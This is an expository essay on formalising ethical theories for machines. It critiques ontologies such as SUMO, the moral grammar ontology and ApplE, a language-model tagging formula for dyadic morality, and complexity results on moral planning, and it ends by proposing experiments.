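One developer, zariuq (2022), in *Formalization of Ethical Theory*, is building an ethics vocabulary in SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, which already defines more than 20,000 concepts. The test case is a surgeon who could take an organ from a healthy patient for a dying one. In plain words, the three rules are:

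```
Deontology       If the healthy patient gives informed consent,
                 the surgeon performs the surgery.

Virtue ethics    If the patient consents and the surgeon is
                 practically wise, the surgeon performs the surgery.

Utilitarianism   The surgeon performs the surgery if and only if
                 utility is higher after it than before it.
```

The rules state what the surgeon does and leave out what is permitted. SUMO can express permission, but zariuq found that the theorem provers handled both permission and numbers poorly. As a result, the encoding cannot describe wrongdoing. The third rule makes a surgery that lowers utility a logical contradiction, and the first implies nothing about a surgeon who operates without consent.

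The utilitarian rule also compares utility before and after an action, when it should compare the outcomes of the available actions. Six people are alive before the bystander throws the switch, and five are alive afterwards. Because utility falls, the rule would prevent the bystander from throwing the switch, although refraining leaves only one person alive. zariuq later concluded that the definitions should start from a "choice point", where an agent has several options.

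The ontology that DeBellis (2018), in *A Universal Moral Grammar (UMG) Ontology*, presented does start from choices. It builds on the idea of an innate moral grammar and covers more than 40 scenarios. One trolley case looks like this:

```
moral choice    jiggle the tracks
alternative     the trolley swerves and hits one hiker
alternative     the trolley kills five hikers
justified by    maximize well-being
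decision        the trolley swerves and hits one hiker
```

Each alternative leads to a state with a stored mean well-being. The utilitarian rule picks the alternative with the higher mean. A fairness rule picks the one with the lower standard deviation, which measures how unequal people's well-being is. Suppose one policy leaves 95% of people at −1 and the rest at 100, while another leaves everyone at 4. The means are 4.05 and 4, so the utilitarian rule picks the first policy. The fairness rule picks the second because its standard deviation is zero.

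DeBellis prefers the mean to the total because the total could be higher for a thousand miserable people than for a hundred fulfilled ones. But the mean depends on whether the dead are included. If each survivor counts as 1 and each death as 0, hitting one of the six hikers gives a mean of 5/6 and hitting five gives 1/6. If only survivors count, both means are 1, so the rule ranks neither action above the other. The vocabulary doesn't specify whether to include the dead, so whoever enters the figures has to decide.

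The printed rule works as intended only when there are two alternatives, because it compares alternatives in pairs and makes the better one in each pair the decision. With three alternatives whose means are 3, 2 and 1, it selects the first because 3 is more than 2, and also the second because 2 is more than 1. The ontology allows at most one decision.

Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2025), in *ApplE*, offer a broader vocabulary, with terms for intentions, principles, roles, places and times as well as consequences. In their main example, a doctor prescribes thirty opioid tablets to a teenager after dental surgery. The doctor means well and wants to spare the patient repeat visits, but the dose breaches policy and the patient becomes addicted. A rule labels the action wrong if this sum is below zero:

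```
severity × utility × duration of a consequence
   + intention + principle violated + principle upheld
```

Some invented scores show how the rule works:

| | Addiction | Pain relief |
|---|---|---|
| Severity × utility × duration | 3 × −1 × 3 = −9 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Good intention | 1 | 1 |
| Principle violated (do no harm) | −1 | −1 |
| Principle upheld (do good) | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | −8 | 2 |

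The printed rule applies to one consequence at a time, so the addiction alone makes the prescription wrong, however much good it also did. The rule would also make a life-saving amputation wrong, because losing a limb is severe and permanent. It doesn't account for what else the doctor could have done, such as prescribing fewer tablets.

It also doesn't require the person with the intention to be the person who acts. This makes no difference when the knowledge base has only one doctor, but with two, the program could combine one doctor's prescription with the other's malice. That matters because Aijaz and colleagues want to use the vocabulary for large collections of cases.

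The tests showed that the ontology was consistent and answered queries as expected, but not that its verdicts are sound. In the opioid case, the story given to the encoders already says that the doctor was at fault. Aijaz and colleagues accept that their rules suit clear cases better than morally grey ones, for which they suggest adding a learning model or a program that reasons from past cases.

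A shared vocabulary makes encodings easier to compare, but someone still has to decide what caused what. The opioid encoding attaches both consequences directly to the prescription, with no arrow between them, so a program cannot determine whether a harm was a means or a side effect.

### Letting a language model do the tagging

Language models have removed the need for simplified English. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Varshney, 2026) proposes using a language model to read an ordinary description of a situation, then a formula to compute how wrong the act will seem. The formula comes from psychologist Kurt Gray's theory that people reduce every moral situation to two parties, an agent who does harm and a "patient" who suffers it.

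The language model identifies the agent, the patient and the harmful act. It then rates how intentional the agent was (A), how vulnerable the patient is (P) and how far the act caused the harm (H). The rest is arithmetic:

```
wrongness  =  k × (A × P × H)^α
```

The factor k is higher for acts that break a taboo, and α represents how strongly a community reacts. When k and α are both 1 and the ratings are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, wrongness is 0.36. If the harm was an accident and A is 0.1, wrongness falls to 0.04. Damage to a rock scores zero because a rock cannot suffer.

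A reader can inspect the three ratings and repeat the calculation, which nobody can do with a verdict straight from a language model. But the formula cannot correct a bad rating. If the model rates the agent's intention at 0.9 for one wording of a story and 0.6 for another, wrongness drops by a third, or by more than half if α is 2. Varshney reports no experiments, so the proposal has no figures for how often the tags are right or how much they change when someone rewords the story.

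The rating for H also depends on a disputed choice between tests of causation. To rate how far the crew caused the heaviest passenger's death, the language model must in effect apply either the but-for test or one of its rivals, but it returns only a number. When an encoder writes equations instead, others can at least see which test the encoder chose.

Larger groups are also difficult to represent because the template has room for only two parties. Varshney merges the five people on the track into one patient and divides the group's vulnerability among them. The total vulnerability stays constant as the group grows, so a million people count as much as five unless the language model rates the harm as greater. Dividing vulnerability this way is meant to explain why people feel less outrage per victim as the number of victims rises. It may describe people well, but a machine that used it to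 choose between tracks would have no reason to prefer one death to five.

Typecasting, another part of the theory, is the idea that people who see someone as a powerful agent find it hard to see the same person as a victim. The printed equation instead makes the agent's intention (A) inversely proportional to the patient's vulnerability (P). If A = c/P, where c is a constant, then A × P is always c, and neither rating affects the result. A working program would need both ratings for each party.

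Varshney also has the program infer more intention when the outcome is bad, because people do. This builds in the circularity that critics of double effect complained about, in which disapproval of a result helps determine whether it was intended. The proposal is therefore better suited to predicting how the public will react to an act than to deciding whether to perform it.

A language model could write structural equations instead of three ratings, which would distinguish means from side effects, but errors would accumulate as the graph grew. If the model got each arrow right 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, a graph with ten arrows would be fully correct about 60% of the time and one with fifty arrows about 8% of the time. Not every wrong arrow changes the verdict, but reversing one arrow between the man's death and the five survivals can change it.

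### How fast the work grows

Even when the graph is correct, n yes-or-no variables have 2^n possible combinations of values. That is 1,024 combinations for ten variables, about a million for twenty and about a billion for thirty.

If the equations are certain and contain no loops, a program only has to solve them in order, once for each option. Doubling the length of a causal chain then only doubles the work. Comparing options gets harder when the agent can combine actions, when the effects are uncertain, or when other agents respond.

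Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, works out the cost of combining actions. To isolate it, he imagines an agent with an oracle that instantly gives the moral value of any plan. The agent may use each action once at most and wants the best plan. If the order of the actions doesn't matter, n actions allow 2 to the power n, minus 1, different plans. If it does matter, the number grows much faster:

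| Available actions | Plans if order is irrelevant | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

An agent that evaluates a million plans a second would need about one second to consider twenty actions in the first case and about 210,000 years in the second. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as n² or n³. Both counts in the table grow faster than that, although they are manageable for four actions.

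### Judging a whole plan

Lindner and colleagues proved that checking a proposed plan is easy for some principles and very hard for others. They judge each plan as a whole because an action that makes things worse for a while may be necessary for a much better result later.

| Principle | What could show that the plan is wrong | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| No act may be bad in itself | a bad act in the plan | polynomial time |
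| Do no harm | a way to avoid a harm by skipping some of the actions | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | among other things, a harm that serves as a means | co-NP-complete |
| Highest total | any reachable state with a higher total | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's first law | any other plan that avoids one of the harms | PSPACE-complete |

"Complete" means at least as hard as every other problem in the class. For co-NP-complete problems, a counterexample is quick to verify, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm that none exists. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers widely believe that its hardest problems are harder than co-NP-complete ones.

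Checking the rule against harm takes a lot of computation because of overdetermination. Suppose an agent wants to make an object visible, and its plan is to switch on an electric light and light a candle. To test whether the lighting is a means to that goal, the program removes the effect of the switch, but the candle still lights the room. If it removes the effect of the candle instead, the electric light is still on. The object stops being visible only when the program removes both effects, which shows that the lighting is a means to the goal. In general, the program may have to do this for every subset of the plan's actions, and a plan with thirty actions has more than a billion subsets.

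This reverses the usual view of which rules are simple. For a single act, adding up outcomes takes almost no work, while double effect needs several tests. For a whole plan, the rule about totals is harder to apply because the program has to check that no other possible plan has a better result. Double effect takes less computation because its formula doesn't compare the plan with others. A version that required the agent to look for less harmful plans would have to search them too.

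Even recognising a dilemma can be computationally hard. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning (2022)* shows that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a moral problem is a moral conflict, meaning that no plan can satisfy all its requirements together.

These results all concern the worst case. Lindner and colleagues prove that the rule against harm is hard to check by building a plan whose actions encode an arbitrary logic puzzle. An evacuation plan or a medication schedule may never have that structure.

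### Uncertain effects and other agents

Stenseke's version of the trolley problem includes uncertainty about how the emergency arose. Eight yes-or-no variables represent, among other things, whether it is a public holiday, whether it is raining, how many operators are at work, whether they are stressed and whether a trolley has run away. Arrows between the variables carry probabilities, so a program can calculate how likely a death is on a rainy public holiday.

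The time needed to reason over such a network depends more on its shape than its size. For fifty yes-or-no variables in a single chain, a standard method needs on the order of 50 × 2² = 200 steps, although the variables have about 10¹⁵ combinations. If many variables depend on many others, no known method is fast in every case. Approximating the probabilities to a guaranteed accuracy is also intractable in general. One fast approximation method works if the network contains no probabilities near zero. But a machine that could kill someone has to reason about such probabilities, like a one-in-a-million chance that a manoeuvre is fatal.

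The time Hammond and Belle's program needs to calculate blame grows in the same way. In the worst case, it doubles with each additional yes-or-no variable, though in practice the program can skip situations with zero probability. The causal program that implements the NESS test avoids this growth by treating effects as certain.

If a machine sees only part of its surroundings and has to plan without a time limit, finding the best policy is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. When there are several agents, each may base its choice on what it expects the others to do. Stenseke lists results showing that coordinating several agents can be harder than planning for one, even when they share a goal. None of the trolley cases involves agents anticipating each other's choices, because the people on the tracks never move.

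### Approximate everywhere or stay narrow

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that developers should aim for the best result their resources allow. People also manage with limited time and knowledge, and he argues that a moral theory meant to guide action should not require calculations its followers cannot carry out. On this view, a robot that examines the hundred most promising plans and picks the best does nothing wrong by not examining the rest.

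But approximation weakens the main argument for explicit encodings, because a reader can check the arithmetic behind a chosen plan but cannot see a better plan that the program never examined. How long to search is also a moral decision, because a rescue robot that searches for longer may find a safer route but arrive too late. Stenseke recognises that such trade-offs may need moral justification.

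The other response is to use explicit encodings only for narrow, well-described tasks. If a medication robot considers ten yes-or-no facts and three options, there are 1,024 possible situations and 3,072 verdicts. The developer can compute all of them before the robot enters a home, and a nurse can review any that look wrong. Worst-case results are not an obstacle at this size, and Stenseke accepts this for small inputs. He also suggests that moral benchmarks make more sense for particular domains than for machines in general.

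But a narrow task can widen without warning. If the patient collapses during a reminder about tablets, a robot with facts only about tablets has no outcome for the collapse and may carry on with the reminder. Noticing that the situation no longer fits the encoding is a problem of perception, which the encoding cannot solve.

The complexity results describe the worst case, not how often it occurs, so they are not enough to choose between these responses. In one useful experiment, researchers would take causal graphs of increasing size, have a language model turn each into a story, and have a second model recover the graph from the story. They could compare each recovered graph with the original to count missing causes, reversed arrows and omitted people, then reword the stories and count how many verdicts change. If accuracy held up as the graphs grew from five variables to fifty, broad use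 with approximate reasoning would look realistic, but if it collapsed after ten, developers should keep to small domains.

The reasoning needs a separate test. On problems small enough to search exhaustively, researchers could compare the results of that search with those of a faster, approximate program and record how much harm each of the program's mistakes would do. An error rate of 1% is tolerable if the program confuses two nearly equal plans, but not if its errors cluster in the rare cases that involve a death. For the narrow systems, the deciding figures would be how many times a month a robot in a real home meets a situation that its encoding does not cover, and how often it detects this.
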